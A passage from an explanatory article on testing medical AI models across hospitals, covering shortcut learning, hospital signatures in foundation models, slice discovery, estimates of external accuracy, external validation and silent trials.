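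Federated training performed nearly as well as pooling but did not improve on local training. In a comparison that used shorter training runs, the better federated method's AUC was 0.010 to 0.019 lower than the pooled model's. Compared with the local models, its AUC was 0.001 higher in Chicago, 0.002 lower at Northwestern and 0.008 lower in Boston. Five to ten rounds of averaging gave nearly all the benefit. Federated training therefore solved much of the problem of access to records, but that problem was not what limited accuracy at these three hospitals.

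Federated training was more useful when local data were scarce. When the researchers reduced the number of local patients, a federated model trained at the other two hospitals usually did better than a model trained on the few that remained. Local models caught up once they had about 3,000 patients to train on, though the number varied with the hospital and the measure.

### Large pretrained models and the hospital's signature

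Foundation models are trained on very large collections, with the aim of adding even more variety. But a larger collection does not directly train a network to discard information about the hospital. If the scanner affects an image, a network that summarises images well may record the scanner's effect along with the anatomy.

Ordinary networks retain such information. Compton and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify the hospital from the internal features of their disease networks. It was almost perfectly accurate, even for hospitals whose films were not used to train the disease network. The same features predicted disease with only 70% to 80% accuracy. The researchers also cite a 2019 study in which the features of a network with random, untrained weights tended to group images by scanner. The signature is present before training begins, so a foundation model would have to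 remove it.

A retained hospital signature does harm only if the final classifier uses it. If a developer trains that classifier at several hospitals that differ in how common the disease is, the signature helps predict the disease, so the classifier can learn to use it. At a single hospital, the signature is the same for every patient and can't help with prediction, although differences between that hospital's machines remain.

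In their 2022 preprint *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues gave an early warning that pretraining can preserve unwanted information. They studied a model pretrained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays from India and the United States. Developers could obtain the model's features for an image but couldn't change the model. Glocker and colleagues trained classifiers on its features for Stanford X-rays and compared them with an ordinary network trained on the same X-rays.

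In the foundation model's features that mainly reflected disease, ten of 12 comparisons between the sexes and between racial groups showed significant differences, compared with four of 12 for the ordinary network. The classifiers built on the foundation model also performed worse overall. For detecting fluid around the lungs, their score (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) was 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients than their average across groups.

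All the test films came from Stanford, so the study can't show whether the hospital can be identified from the features. The ordinary network also had an advantage, because training could adjust all of it to Stanford's films, while the foundation model stayed fixed. Glocker and colleagues point out that a developer who can retrain the whole model might override some of its biases, but would need more data to do so.

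More recent evidence gives little reason to expect larger training datasets to solve the problem. The eight foundation models that Li and colleagues tested in 2025 still seemed to rely on chest tubes, which are a shortcut but don't identify the hospital. In RSNA's *AI Chest X-ray Model Analysis Reveals Race and Sex Bias* (2023), Glocker said that "dataset size alone does not guarantee a better or fairer model".

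Pretraining does clearly help hospitals with little data. Glocker and colleagues cite a case in which the foundation model's developers trained a tuberculosis classifier on only 45 X-rays and reached an AUC of 0.95. A small hospital could not train a whole network on so few X-rays. Even with pretraining, though, it would need many more patients to test the classifier.

### A model that stays at one hospital

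The remedies so far try to make one model work in many places. Futoma and colleagues argued in 2020 that a model need not do so if it works where doctors use it. On this view, a local model may reasonably use doctors' habits, such as when they order lactate tests.

The three-hospital study supports this argument for large hospitals. Every event model did better at its own hospital than either model from the other two, and training on pooled data added little. Local tuning is a compromise in which a hospital starts with a model from other hospitals and continues training it on local patients. Epic's customers do this with the second version of its sepsis model. Burkhart and colleagues cite a study that moved models from Stanford to hospitals in Boston and Toronto, where the models quickly matched the best local results after further training on local records.

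Small hospitals often lack the data for either approach. Local models became competitive at 3,000 patients, but even that many may be too few for a rare outcome. At the rates in the three-hospital study, 3,000 patients would include about 240 deaths but only 18 cases of dangerously low potassium. The average over 12 outcomes can hide poor predictions for the rarest. Burkhart and colleagues suggest that a hospital with little data begin with a federated model and rely more on local training as its records accumulate.

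Local training also leaves shortcuts within the hospital, such as chest drains and differences between departments' machines. A developer who trains a model locally does not have to move it to another hospital, but still has to find out what the model uses to make its predictions.

The data at a local model's own hospital can also come to differ from the data it was trained on, for example after the laboratory changes a test or doctors change which antibiotics they prescribe. When Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues trained on earlier patients and tested on later ones, the AUC was about 0.04 lower on average than when they mixed the periods. That is more than the event model lost by moving between hospitals, although the tasks differ too much for a close comparison.

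## Checks that need no patient records from another hospital

Developers who can't get another hospital's records can still search the data they already have for weaknesses and roughly estimate how the model will perform elsewhere.

### Comparing the model with the site alone

The simplest check is to count the patients with and without the disease at each site, then do the same for each scanner and department. If the proportions differ, the developer can build a second model whose only input is the site, and compare its AUC with the clinical model's on the same patients. If the clinical model's AUC is no higher, it may reflect differences between sites rather than signs of the disease.

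*When Participant Disjoint Validation Is Not Enough to Establish Generalization* (Sifat, Akter and colleagues, 2026) did this with WearGait-PD, a public dataset on how people with and without Parkinson's disease walk. The study used 159 measurements from a pressure-sensitive walkway for each of 133 participants at three sites.

| Site | With Parkinson's | Without | Average age, with | Average age, without |
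|---|---|---|---|---|
| JHOC | 49 | 0 | 66 | |
| Bayview | 0 | 49 | | 79 |
| VA-Seattle | 16 | 19 | 70 | 68 |

As with Mount Sinai and the NIH, the counts show how well a program could do using only the site. A program that gives everyone from JHOC the highest score and everyone from Bayview the lowest would correctly rank 4,116 of the 4,420 pairs of one person with Parkinson's and one without. It would tie on the other 304, in which both people come from Seattle, so its AUC would be 0.97.

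The researchers' site-only model had an AUC of 0.955 on participants left out of its training. A model using the walking measurements had an AUC of 0.882, which would have looked good in an ordinary internal test. But adding those measurements to a model that already had the site, age and sex didn't improve its AUC, which was 0.950 with them and 0.953 without.

Only Seattle had participants both with and without Parkinson's. A model trained and tested on walking data from Seattle had an AUC of 0.668, and one trained on walking data from the other two sites had an AUC of 0.576 when tested in Seattle. Because Seattle had just 35 participants, both confidence intervals include 0.5, the level of chance. The measurements may contain useful signs of Parkinson's, but this dataset can't show that they do.

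Age is one possible explanation for the high pooled result. The patients at JHOC were on average 13 years younger than the healthy participants at Bayview, so a model could learn to treat an older person's walk as a sign of health. In Seattle the patients were slightly older than the healthy participants, so the same rule would tend to mistake patients for healthy people. The three sites used the same equipment models and procedures, so standard equipment does not remove this kind of problem.

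A developer can also train a model to predict the site from the clinical data, as researchers did with X-rays in 2018. In the Parkinson's data, such a model could succeed just by detecting the disease, so Sifat and colleagues ran the test separately in people with and without Parkinson's. The walking measurements predicted the site in both groups, and especially well among the patients.

These checks depend on correct site records. In an early analysis, the researchers merged JHOC and Bayview into one site. The merged site would have had 49 people with Parkinson's and 49 without, close to the balance in Seattle. The site-only AUC would have been about 0.52, so the table would not have shown the problem even though it was still in the data.

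A single hospital can use the machine or department in place of the site. If the hospital has only one type of machine, there is nothing to compare. A high site-only AUC shows that the clinical model could use the site, but doesn't prove that it does.

### Searching for groups of patients the model gets wrong

Slice discovery is an automated search for groups of similar cases in which a model does badly. It can find a group that nobody has labelled. Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, applied it to networks that detect pneumothorax, in four steps:

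1. They ran each film through the network and saved the numbers in its last layer before the output. These numbers, called an embedding, are the network's summary of the film.
2. They added a small layer that compressed the summary to 128 numbers, and trained it to keep whatever helped the prediction.
3. A clustering program grouped films with similar numbers. It handled films with and without a pneumothorax separately, so that missed cases and false alarms did not end up in the same group.
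4. They ranked the groups by how wrong the network's predictions were, then compared the best and worst groups to see how the films differed.

For the ranking they used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated risk *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for disease and 0 for no disease:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A patient with a pneumothorax and a stated risk of 0.2 adds (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 to the sum. The AUC would not work here because each group contains only diseased or only healthy patients.

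Earlier researchers had found that chest X-ray networks performed differently in men and women, even after training on equal numbers of each. A later study had ruled out breast shadows as the cause. The slice search pointed to chest drains, which differed in frequency between the best and worst groups. The network gave higher scores to films with drains in both sexes, whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax. (One sentence in the paper gives the worst groups the opposite pattern from the one these scores would produce, which is probably a slip.)

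In the Stanford films, about half of the men and half of the women with a pneumothorax had a drain. Among patients without a pneumothorax, 23.0% of men and 14.7% of women had one. A program that recognised only drains would therefore have an AUC of 0.64 in men and 0.68 in women. So a network that relied partly on drains could perform differently in men and women without using any difference in their anatomy.

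Olesen and colleagues then tested the network on men and women with the same proportion of drains. The difference between the sexes, which had been statistically significant (p < 0.001), no longer was (p > 0.1). This suggests that drains explain much of the difference, although a non-significant result doesn't prove that no difference remains. The best and worst groups also differed in the patients' other illnesses.

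With the same search, the researchers also found a shortcut they had not known about. In a network for atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung, the groups differed in how many films showed heart monitor cables.

| Films | Cables visible, worst group | Cables visible, best group |
|---|---|---|
| Without atelectasis | 95% | 10% |
| With atelectasis | 50% | 99% |

One would expect this from a network that treats the cables as a sign of atelectasis. It raises false alarms on healthy patients with cables and does best on sick patients who have them. The researchers had to label only 400 films to find this, because they knew from the search where to look.

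A person still has to recognise what the films in a group have in common, which may be impossible if it isn't visible. The search also can't isolate a feature that every film shares, such as a label the hospital prints on all of them.

### Grouping films by image quality

In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) raise another objection to searching embeddings. Training encourages a network to ignore differences between films that don't help it recognise disease, such as sharpness and noise, so its embeddings may omit the differences that cause errors. They instead group the films by properties of the image itself.

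A mathematical operation called a Fourier transform breaks an image down into patterns, from broad areas of light and dark to fine grain. The researchers, who work at the company AZmed, measured the strength of the patterns at each level of fineness and grouped films whose strength profiles had a similar shape. They combined all groups of fewer than ten films into one set of unusual films.

Networks trained on Stanford films were tested on three other collections. For fluid around the lungs in the NIH films, the AUC was 0.835 overall but 0.645 in the worst group. Splitting the same films by age, sex or X-ray direction gave AUCs between 0.824 and 0.863, so these ordinary subgroups did not reveal the problem. The networks did worse than average on the unusual films in seven of the nine combinations of disease and collection, and better in the other two.

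However, the networks did about as well on Stanford's unusual test films as on the rest of its test films. The large drops appeared only in labelled films from other hospitals. A developer with only Stanford's films could have found some groups with lower accuracy, but not the weakness that mattered most at the NIH.

It is also unclear how often embeddings omit these differences. Compton and colleagues could identify the hospital almost perfectly from the internal features of their disease networks. Even if an embedding contains this information, it may have too little influence on how the films cluster. Running both searches takes little extra work once the films have labels.

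### Changing the image on purpose

A developer can also change one thing in an image and compare the model's output before and after.

| Change | Expected result | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Cover the lungs | The network can no longer detect a lung disease | The AUC stays well above 0.5 |
| Remove or swap the side markers | The score stays the same | The score changes |
| Alter contrast or resolution slightly | The score stays about the same | Many films cross the threshold |
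| Add one disease to a normal film | The score for that disease rises | Scores for unrelated diseases rise too |

In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) covered the clinically relevant parts of chest X-rays and eye photographs. Every network trained on the Spanish chest X-ray collection still did better than chance, whichever part the researchers covered. On the eye photographs, networks for glaucoma (damage to the optic nerve) behaved more as expected, though the researchers found a possible misleading clue in one collection.

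A network can score above chance on masked X-rays without using anything irrelevant. An X-ray with the lungs masked still shows the heart, the patient's build and any tubes, and some of these have a real connection with disease. The edge of the mask can also reveal the shape of the lung. Sourget and colleagues asked a radiology resident to read masked X-rays, which helps to show how much a doctor could still infer from them.

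Swapping the side markers on X-rays, as DeGrave and colleagues did with COVID-19 images, tests whether a model relies on one particular local clue. After changing contrast or resolution, the developer needs to check alerts as well as the AUC, because a change that lowers every score equally leaves the AUC the same but can push some scores below the alert threshold.

The developer also has to choose the right changes to test. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department's machines stored films with inverted colours. A test limited to small changes in contrast would have missed that difference, even though it existed within one hospital.

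Newer software can add a disease to an image, and *RoentMod* (2025) describes a program that did this to normal films from the Boston collection. In every model, adding one disease changed the scores for all the other diseases tested. For instance, adding fluid in the lungs changed the score for a hernia. The foundation model Ark+ relied least on such links between diseases, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for the other findings by 20 to 58 percentiles.

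Some of these links may be reasonable, since certain diseases occur together. The editing program could also have changed more of the film than intended, in which case the model's response would be partly correct. A doctor should therefore inspect the edited films before a developer blames the model.

### Estimating outside accuracy from scrambled images

Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, tried to estimate how much accuracy a model would lose at other hospitals. They trained and tested a network in the usual way. They then randomly rearranged the pixels within every image, and trained and tested the same kind of network on the scrambled images.

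Scrambling destroys the anatomy but keeps the number of pixels at each brightness. A network that still recognises the disease must be using overall brightness or contrast, which often depend on the scanner and its settings. The researchers assume that this part of the accuracy will not transfer to another hospital, so they subtract it:

estimated external AUC = internal AUC − scrambled AUC + 0.5

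The 0.5 is there because an AUC of 0.5 on scrambled data means the model is guessing, which should lead to no correction. The method also works on heart tracings and clinical notes if the developer scrambles the order of the tracing or the words and letters of the note. The table shows five of the 11 comparisons.

| Training data | External data | Internal AUC | Scrambled AUC | Estimated external AUC | Actual external AUC |
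|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston chest X-rays | Stanford | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Stanford chest X-rays | Boston | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Public COVID-19 X-rays | The researchers' hospital network | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Lung sounds | A collection from Jordan | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| German heart tracings | A Russian hospital | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |

(Because of rounding, some estimates differ by 0.01 from what the columns give.)

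Ong Ly and colleagues report that the method comes within 4% of the true external AUC on average, but in that average, estimates that are too high cancel out estimates that are too low. The average absolute error, calculated from their results, was about 0.05. Using the internal AUC as the prediction would have given an error of about 0.19, so the correction is still a large improvement.

The estimate's small average error is less impressive than it looks, because the external AUCs all lay between 0.58 and 0.77. Guessing 0.68 for every comparison would have missed by only about 0.06 on average, although nobody could have known in advance that 0.68 was the right guess. At both external hospitals, the uncorrected internal AUC of the network trained on Stanford films was closer to the actual AUC than the estimate was.

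The method can be too pessimistic, as it was for the heart tracings. The estimated AUC was 0.52, which would make the model nearly useless, but the actual AUC was 0.70. Some of the information that survived scrambling was probably real, because a network trained on scrambled German tracings had an AUC of 0.60 on scrambled Russian ones, compared with an average of 0.52 for such tests.

The estimate can also be too high. If sick patients' films had the marker in the left corner and healthy patients' films had it in the right, scrambling would remove the difference. The scrambled network would fail, and the method would not correct for that shortcut. The researchers warn that the estimate is not a strict lower bound. For such cases, they suggest using the same formula with other changes to the films, such as covering the lungs.

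### Matching another hospital's published statistics

A hospital that can't share records may still publish a table of its patients' ages, illnesses and outcomes. El-Hay and Yanover use such a table to give some of the training hospital's patients more weight than others (*Estimating Model Performance on External Samples from Their Limited Statistical Characteristics*, 2022).

Suppose 20% of the diseased patients at the training hospital are over 65, compared with 60% at the other hospital. Each older patient gets a weight of 3 and each younger one a weight of 0.5, so older patients make up 60% of the weighted total. If the model finds 90% of cases in younger patients and 60% in older ones, its sensitivity is 84% at the training hospital and an estimated 72% at the other.

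With many characteristics, a program has to find the weights. Let zᵢ list the characteristics of patient *i*, including the outcome, and let μ be the other hospital's published averages. The weights must satisfy

Σ wᵢzᵢ = μ, with Σ wᵢ = 1 and every wᵢ ≥ 0

Many sets of weights may do this, so the program chooses the one closest to equal weights. The developer then calculates the AUC on the weighted patients.

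In simulations with 5,000 patients, the true AUC fell by a little over 0.11 between the internal and external data. The estimate of the external AUC was off by an average of 0.011 when the patient characteristics were related in the same way in both datasets, and by 0.043 when those relationships differed strongly. Published tables rarely report these relationships, so a developer would usually not know which case applied.

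El-Hay, Reps and Yanover (2023), in *Estimating model performance on external data sources from their summary statistics*, tested the method on five large US databases, using models that predicted problems such as seizures and fractures in people treated for depression. For most models that used age, sex and 84 items of medical history, the estimate was closer to the external AUC than the internal AUC was. For models that used only age and sex, the estimate was sometimes further away.

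The method estimated the Brier score very accurately for both kinds of model, possibly because the outcomes were rare. If 1% of patients have a seizure, a model that gives everyone a 1% risk has a Brier score of 0.0099, and a useful model scores only slightly lower. The score then depends mostly on how common seizures are and only slightly on whether the model can rank patients.

Weighting the internal data can't make up for kinds of patients who are missing from it. In one of the databases 97.2% of people were 65 or older, and in another only 0.7% were. The method gave no estimate for some pairs of databases, possibly because their patients overlapped too little. Giving no estimate is safer than giving a wrong one, but the software can't detect every such gap. Image models have a further problem because a published table of ages and illnesses doesn't describe the scanner.

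### Using outside images without diagnoses

Sometimes another hospital can supply images but has nobody to label them. Developers can then estimate the model's accuracy from its predicted risks, as long as those risks are well calibrated.

Suppose the model flags every patient with a stated risk *p* above 0.5. If it flags a patient, the chance that it is right is *p*. If it doesn't, the chance is 1 − *p*. In both cases this is the larger of the two numbers, so the expected accuracy over *n* patients is

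(1/n) Σ max(pᵢ, 1 − pᵢ)

For five films with stated risks of 0.95, 0.80, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05, the chances of being right are 0.95, 0.80, 0.60, 0.90 and 0.95. The expected accuracy is their average, 84%.

Accuracy is not very informative when a disease is rare, since a model that never raises an alert is 99% accurate at a prevalence of 1%. The same reasoning can estimate sensitivity. The five risks add up to 2.30 expected cases, and the two flagged films account for 1.75 of them, so the expected sensitivity is 1.75 / 2.30, or 76%.

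All of this fails once the model loses calibration. Two hospitals might each supply 100 films, all with a stated risk of 0.9. At the first, 90 of the patients have the disease, and at the second only 60 do. The formula estimates 90% accuracy for both, but the model's actual accuracy at the second hospital is 60%. No calculation based on the scores alone could tell the two hospitals apart, because the scores are identical.

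*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) also says, in general terms, that unlabelled data can't determine a model's accuracy without an assumption that links the new hospital to the old one. The tool it describes, MOVAL, handles a change in prevalence comparatively well. The paper still recommends manual review or more labels if the estimated accuracy is too low for the intended use, or if the estimated prevalence is far from that in the original data.

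Assuming that a model is calibrated is risky. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) cites evidence that medical imaging models are often overconfident even when they are wrong. Overconfidence makes the formula overestimate accuracy.

A model can also be well calibrated at its original sites but poorly calibrated elsewhere. *Development of a nomogram for identifying prevalent medication discrepancy* describes a model developed on 328 dialysis patients at four centres. When the researchers corrected for overfitting by repeatedly resampling their own patients, the AUC was 0.701 and the calibration slope was 0.867, fairly close to the ideal of 1. When they left out one centre at a time and tested the model there, the pooled AUC was 0.601 and the slopes ranged from 0.059 to 1.992. The individual slopes are imprecise because each centre had at most 100 patients, but the resampling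 results gave little indication of such a wide range.

### How a model could pass every check and still fail

Suppose a hospital takes all its chest X-rays with one type of machine, and another hospital's machine sharpens edges in its images. A network trained at the first hospital might misclassify a sharpened rib or skin fold as the edge of a collapsed lung.

The first hospital's table of diagnoses by machine would have only one row. A slice search would find no group of sharpened films, because the hospital has none. If brightness were unrelated to disease at the first hospital, the scrambled network would have an AUC of 0.5 and the estimate would equal the internal AUC. The second hospital's published statistics would not cover sharpening. A stress test could reveal the weakness, but only if the developer thought to sharpen the images.

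Results from other hospitals reduce this uncertainty but do not remove it. *Instability of the AUROC of clinical prediction models* (2025) finds that a model's AUC varies so much between validations that its AUC in a new setting remains highly uncertain, and that existing methods understate this uncertainty.

A failed check is therefore more informative than a passed one. The counts by site are enough to reject 0.882 as evidence that the walking model detects Parkinson's disease, and the slice search gave a specific reason to distrust the atelectasis network in patients with heart monitors. El-Hay and colleagues recommend their method for comparing candidate models and discarding poor ones early, but they expect that a real external test will probably still be necessary.

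## Testing at the hospitals where a model will be used, and who requires it

A developer with access to patient data from other hospitals can test a model in three main ways, each closer to routine use than the last. Leave-one-site-out testing trains the model on all the hospitals but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each hospital. A retrospective external test runs the finished model on another hospital's stored records. A silent trial runs it on data from current patients without showing clinicians the output.

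### Leaving one hospital out

A developer with data from three hospitals can train a model on two and test it on the third, then repeat this until each hospital has been the test hospital once. Each patient's prediction then comes from a model trained only on patients from the other two hospitals.

In *Machine Learning–Based Prediction of Major Postoperative Complications After Noncardiac Surgery*, Nishino, Mase and colleagues (2026) did this with 35,702 adults at three hospitals of Nippon Medical School in Japan. Their models used facts known before planned surgery, measurements from the operation and vital signs six hours later to predict whether a patient would have a major complication within 30 days, such as an infection, a second operation or death. About 10.9% of patients had one.

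The researchers used only data from the two training hospitals to fill in missing values, choose the settings and adjust the model's predicted risks. Using the third hospital's patients in any step would have given the model an advantage it wouldn't have at a new hospital.

The table gives the range across a logistic regression and two kinds of model that combine decision trees. A perfectly calibrated model has a calibration slope of 1 and an intercept of 0.

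| Test patients | AUC | Calibration slope | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random fifth of patients from all three hospitals | 0.808–0.825 | 0.887–0.954 | |
| Later patients at the same three hospitals | 0.826–0.838 | 1.000–1.048 | −0.045 to 0.034 |
| Each hospital left out in turn | 0.810–0.817 | 0.875–0.902 | −0.367 to −0.222 |

The models ranked patients at an unfamiliar hospital about as well as at familiar ones, but their predicted risks were less reliable there and too high on average. The calibration slope was also below 1 in the random test, so the change of hospital can't fully explain the low slope.

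The errors also differed between hospitals. At two of them, the models generally overestimated risk. At the third, the logistic regression had a calibration slope of 1.238 and an intercept of 0.582. If the researchers estimated those two numbers together, a predicted risk of 30% corresponded to an actual risk of about 39% there, compared with 27% across all three hospitals. The decision-tree models' calibration was close to ideal at the same hospital, so no single correction would have suited every model.

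The three hospitals were a fairly easy test because they belong to one medical school, use the same payment system, and had similar proportions of patients with complications (9.7% to 11.8%). Nishino and colleagues call their test "semiexternal" and expect that results could differ in community hospitals or abroad.

Leave-one-site-out testing also evaluates a way of building models rather than a finished model. The study produced three versions of each model, each trained on two hospitals. A developer would normally train a final version on all three before release, leaving none of them to test it on. The confidence interval for the pooled AUC can also mislead. It was only about 0.015 wide, but it reflects chance differences among these patients and is little guide to performance at a fourth hospital.

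### Fixing the threshold before an external test

A retrospective external test can examine the exact model a hospital would receive if the researchers fix the threshold before the test. If they instead choose the threshold that works best on the test patients, they report an accuracy that no hospital could have achieved when it first switched the model on. They can also hide a serious failure, such as the fall in specificity that Rafferty and Rajan found when they applied thresholds from the NIH to Spanish films.

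Castilla, D'Amorim and colleagues (2025), in *External Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Triaging System for Chest X-Rays*, tested TRIA, a Brazilian product that separates normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones, on 1,045 X-rays from a São Paulo teaching hospital that had supplied no training data. For each finding, they chose the threshold that gave the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, apparently using the same X-rays they tested it on.

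They then compared four ways of combining the scores for separate findings into one verdict. The best had a sensitivity of 0.845 and a specificity of 0.861, again at a threshold they seem to have fitted to the same films. A rule that imitated the commercial product was significantly less accurate, so a hospital that installs TRIA should not expect to match the study's main figures unless the product now uses the better method. Choosing the threshold afterwards probably inflated the results only slightly, because there were more than 1,000 films, but it could inflate them a lot in a test with 20 cases.

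Researchers can avoid the problem by writing down the model's version, the threshold, the reference standard, the rules for including patients and the lowest acceptable result before anyone runs the model. If the hospital needs its own threshold, it can choose one using data from some local patients and test it on data from others. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) gives a fuller guide to such studies, from assembling a good dataset to judging whether the model is clinically useful.

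### How many patients a test needs

The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on the number of patients with the disease. If the expected sensitivity is *p* and the acceptable margin of error is *d*, the number of diseased patients needed for a 95% confidence interval is approximately

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

To estimate a sensitivity of 0.90 to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, a hospital needs 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or about 138, films that show the disease. If 1% of its films show the disease, it would need about 13,800 consecutive films to find that many.

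| Share of films with the disease | Films needed for 138 cases | Time at 40,000 films a year | Time at 5,000 films a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,380 | 2 weeks | 3 months |
| 1% | 13,800 | 4 months | almost 3 years |

Showing that a model meets a minimum standard takes more cases than estimating its sensitivity. Suppose a hospital will accept a model only if the confidence interval for its sensitivity lies entirely above 0.85. If the true sensitivity is 0.90, about half of tests with 138 cases will by chance give an estimate below 0.90, and their intervals will extend below 0.85. In *The Challenge Dataset*, Sanayei and colleagues calculate that a hospital needs 304 cases to have an 80% chance of showing that such a model meets the standard. If the true sensitivity is 0.95, the hospital needs only 68.

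Testing a model on a subgroup of patients takes even more films. In the NIH test films, only about 20% of pneumothorax cases had no chest drain. A hospital with the same mix would need 690 pneumothorax cases to include 138 without a drain. If 1% of its films show a pneumothorax, it would need 69,000 consecutive films to find that many cases.

### Adding more patients with the disease

A hospital can avoid most of this work by enriching the sample, which means deliberately including more patients with the disease than a random sample would contain. It might select 138 films with a pneumothorax and 138 without. Radiologists would then check 276 films instead of 13,800, and the hospital could still estimate both sensitivity and specificity to within 5 points if each is near 0.90.

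As in the Boston pneumothorax study, the PPV from such an enriched sample is much higher than it would be in ordinary use. Here it is 90%, compared with about 8% at a prevalence of 1%. Enrichment also makes a well-calibrated model seem to underestimate risk, because cases make up a much larger share of the sample than of the hospital's usual patients.

A hospital can recalculate the PPV from its own prevalence, but 138 healthy patients may be too few for a useful answer, because the specificity could be anywhere from 0.85 to 0.95, which gives a PPV from about 6% to 15%. With 3,460 healthy patients, the margin of error on specificity shrinks to 1 percentage point and the PPV lies between about 8% and 9%, ignoring uncertainty in sensitivity. The whole sample would still be about a quarter of the 13,800 films.

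How the hospital finds its extra cases matters more than how many it adds. Castilla and colleagues chose abnormal films by searching radiologists' reports for words such as "pneumothorax" and "opacity". This search can't find a collapsed lung that the radiologist missed, and it may favour obvious cases. They also left out films whose reports neither described a normal chest nor contained one of the words. A safer method is to take every known case from a fixed period and a random sample of everyone else. If the hospital records that it sampled one in 99 healthy patients, for example, it can count each sampled healthy patient 99 times when it estimates the PPV and calibration.

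### Two gaps that hospitals found locally

Sanayei and colleagues tested a third-party model at Trillium Health Partners, a group of community hospitals in Mississauga, Canada. The model was meant to move abnormal chest films up the queue. Its developer reported a sensitivity of 95.9% and a specificity of 93.4%. On the hospitals' 250 most recent suitable films, sensitivity was 75.2% and specificity was 82.9%. The upper limit of the confidence interval for sensitivity was 82.4%, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop in sensitivity.

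The team then added 160 films chosen to be difficult or important. These included 20 pneumothorax cases with chest tubes and 20 without, to check for the drain shortcut. On films with critical, unusual or solitary findings, the model's sensitivity was only 50% to 52.5%. It also missed an obvious case of air in the centre of the chest, which can be a surgical emergency, as did three research models the team tested for comparison. One such miss may be reason enough to delay the model's use, even though results on chosen films don't show how often it fails in practice.

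This took about 400 films, or 1% of the hospitals' yearly total. The team estimated that radiologists could collect over 80% of them within six months by flagging suitable films during normal work.

In *Deep learning for tubes and lines detection in critical illness* (2024), Wongveerasin, Tongdee and Saiviroonporn tested a network at Siriraj Hospital in Bangkok that judges whether breathing tubes, feeding tubes and central venous lines (catheters in large veins) are in the right position. They based it on the winning design from a 2021 competition and trained it on a public collection of 30,083 chest films. Its average AUC was 0.967 on other films from that collection but 0.70 on 303 films from the hospital's intensive care patients.

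| Device | AUC, network | AUC, two senior residents | Abnormal positions in the local films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing tube | 0.72 | 0.83 and 0.85 | 5 of 178 |
| Central venous line | 0.85 | 0.82 and 0.85 | 12 of 148 |
| Feeding tube | 0.54 | 0.61 and 0.60 | 2 of 39 |

The residents also did poorly on feeding tubes, so the films or the reference standard, which came from one radiologist, may account for much of the network's poor result there. The network did clearly worse than the residents on breathing tubes, which suggests a weakness in the network. But the figures for abnormal positions depend on very few patients. The researchers had planned for 5% of cases to be abnormal, or 15 in 300 films, but found only two misplaced feeding tubes.

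The local test also led the researchers to alter the network so that it measured the distance from the tip of the breathing tube to the point where the windpipe divides. They then applied the competition's rules for a correct position, and the AUC for breathing tubes rose from 0.71 to 0.86. Because the rules came from the competition and not from the Bangkok films, the researchers are less likely to have accidentally fitted them to the test patients.

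### What to report for each hospital

A study at several hospitals needs to give the results for each one as well as the average.

| Result for each hospital | Use to a hospital considering the model |
|---|---|
| Numbers of patients with and without the disease | Shows how far chance could have moved the other results |
| Sensitivity and specificity at the threshold fixed beforehand | Shows how many cases the model missed and how often it raised false alarms |
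| PPV and alerts per day | Shows the work for staff at that hospital's prevalence |
| Calibration slope and intercept | Shows whether the stated risks need a local correction |
| The same measures in important subgroups | Can reveal shortcuts, such as reliance on chest drains |
| Lowest and highest result across hospitals | Suggests how poor the result at the next hospital might be |

The range needs careful interpretation because chance alone can make hospitals' results differ. If a model has a true sensitivity of 0.90 at each of five hospitals, and each hospital tests it on 30 cases, the highest and lowest observed sensitivities will typically differ by about 13 percentage points. A wide range is therefore good evidence of a real difference only when each hospital has enough cases.

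Researchers who adjust the threshold at each hospital also need to report the thresholds, which can differ widely, as they did for Epic's second sepsis model.

### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the hospital connects the model to its live data and records the outputs without showing them to clinicians. Researchers later find out which patients had the disease and compare this with the recorded outputs.

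Live data can differ from stored data. An archive may list a blood test result under the time a nurse drew the sample, although the result reached the record two hours later. A retrospective test that uses the earlier time gives the model information it would not have had in live use. A silent trial can also show whether the right images reach the software, whether the output arrives before a radiologist opens the image, and how many alerts staff would receive.

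Hiding the output also avoids the problem with visible sepsis alerts, which can influence who counts as a case.

The hardest part of testing a model at a new hospital is finding the cases it missed. If researchers check only the flagged patients, they can calculate the PPV but not the sensitivity. With a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 and a prevalence of 1%, only about one in 890 unflagged patients has the disease, so a random check of 300 of them would probably find none. The hospital therefore needs a diagnosis for every patient, such as the radiologist's report on each film. Collecting 138 cases would take about four and a half months at 100 films a day and 1% prevalence.

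*Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* recommends a silent trial between retrospective testing and use at the bedside. Nobody acts on the model's output in a silent trial, so only a study in which clinicians see the output can measure whether the model helps patients.

In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) suggest using data from the silent phase to adjust the model to the hospital. This may improve the model, but the results from the silent phase would then apply only to the old version, so the hospital would have to test the adjusted model on new patients before relying on it.

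### One test before sale or many local tests

Wu and colleagues, who audited the FDA's public summaries in 2021, want companies to test devices at several hospitals before authorisation. Youssef and colleagues would replace the external test with local validation, in which each hospital tests the model on its own patients before using it and repeats the test regularly.

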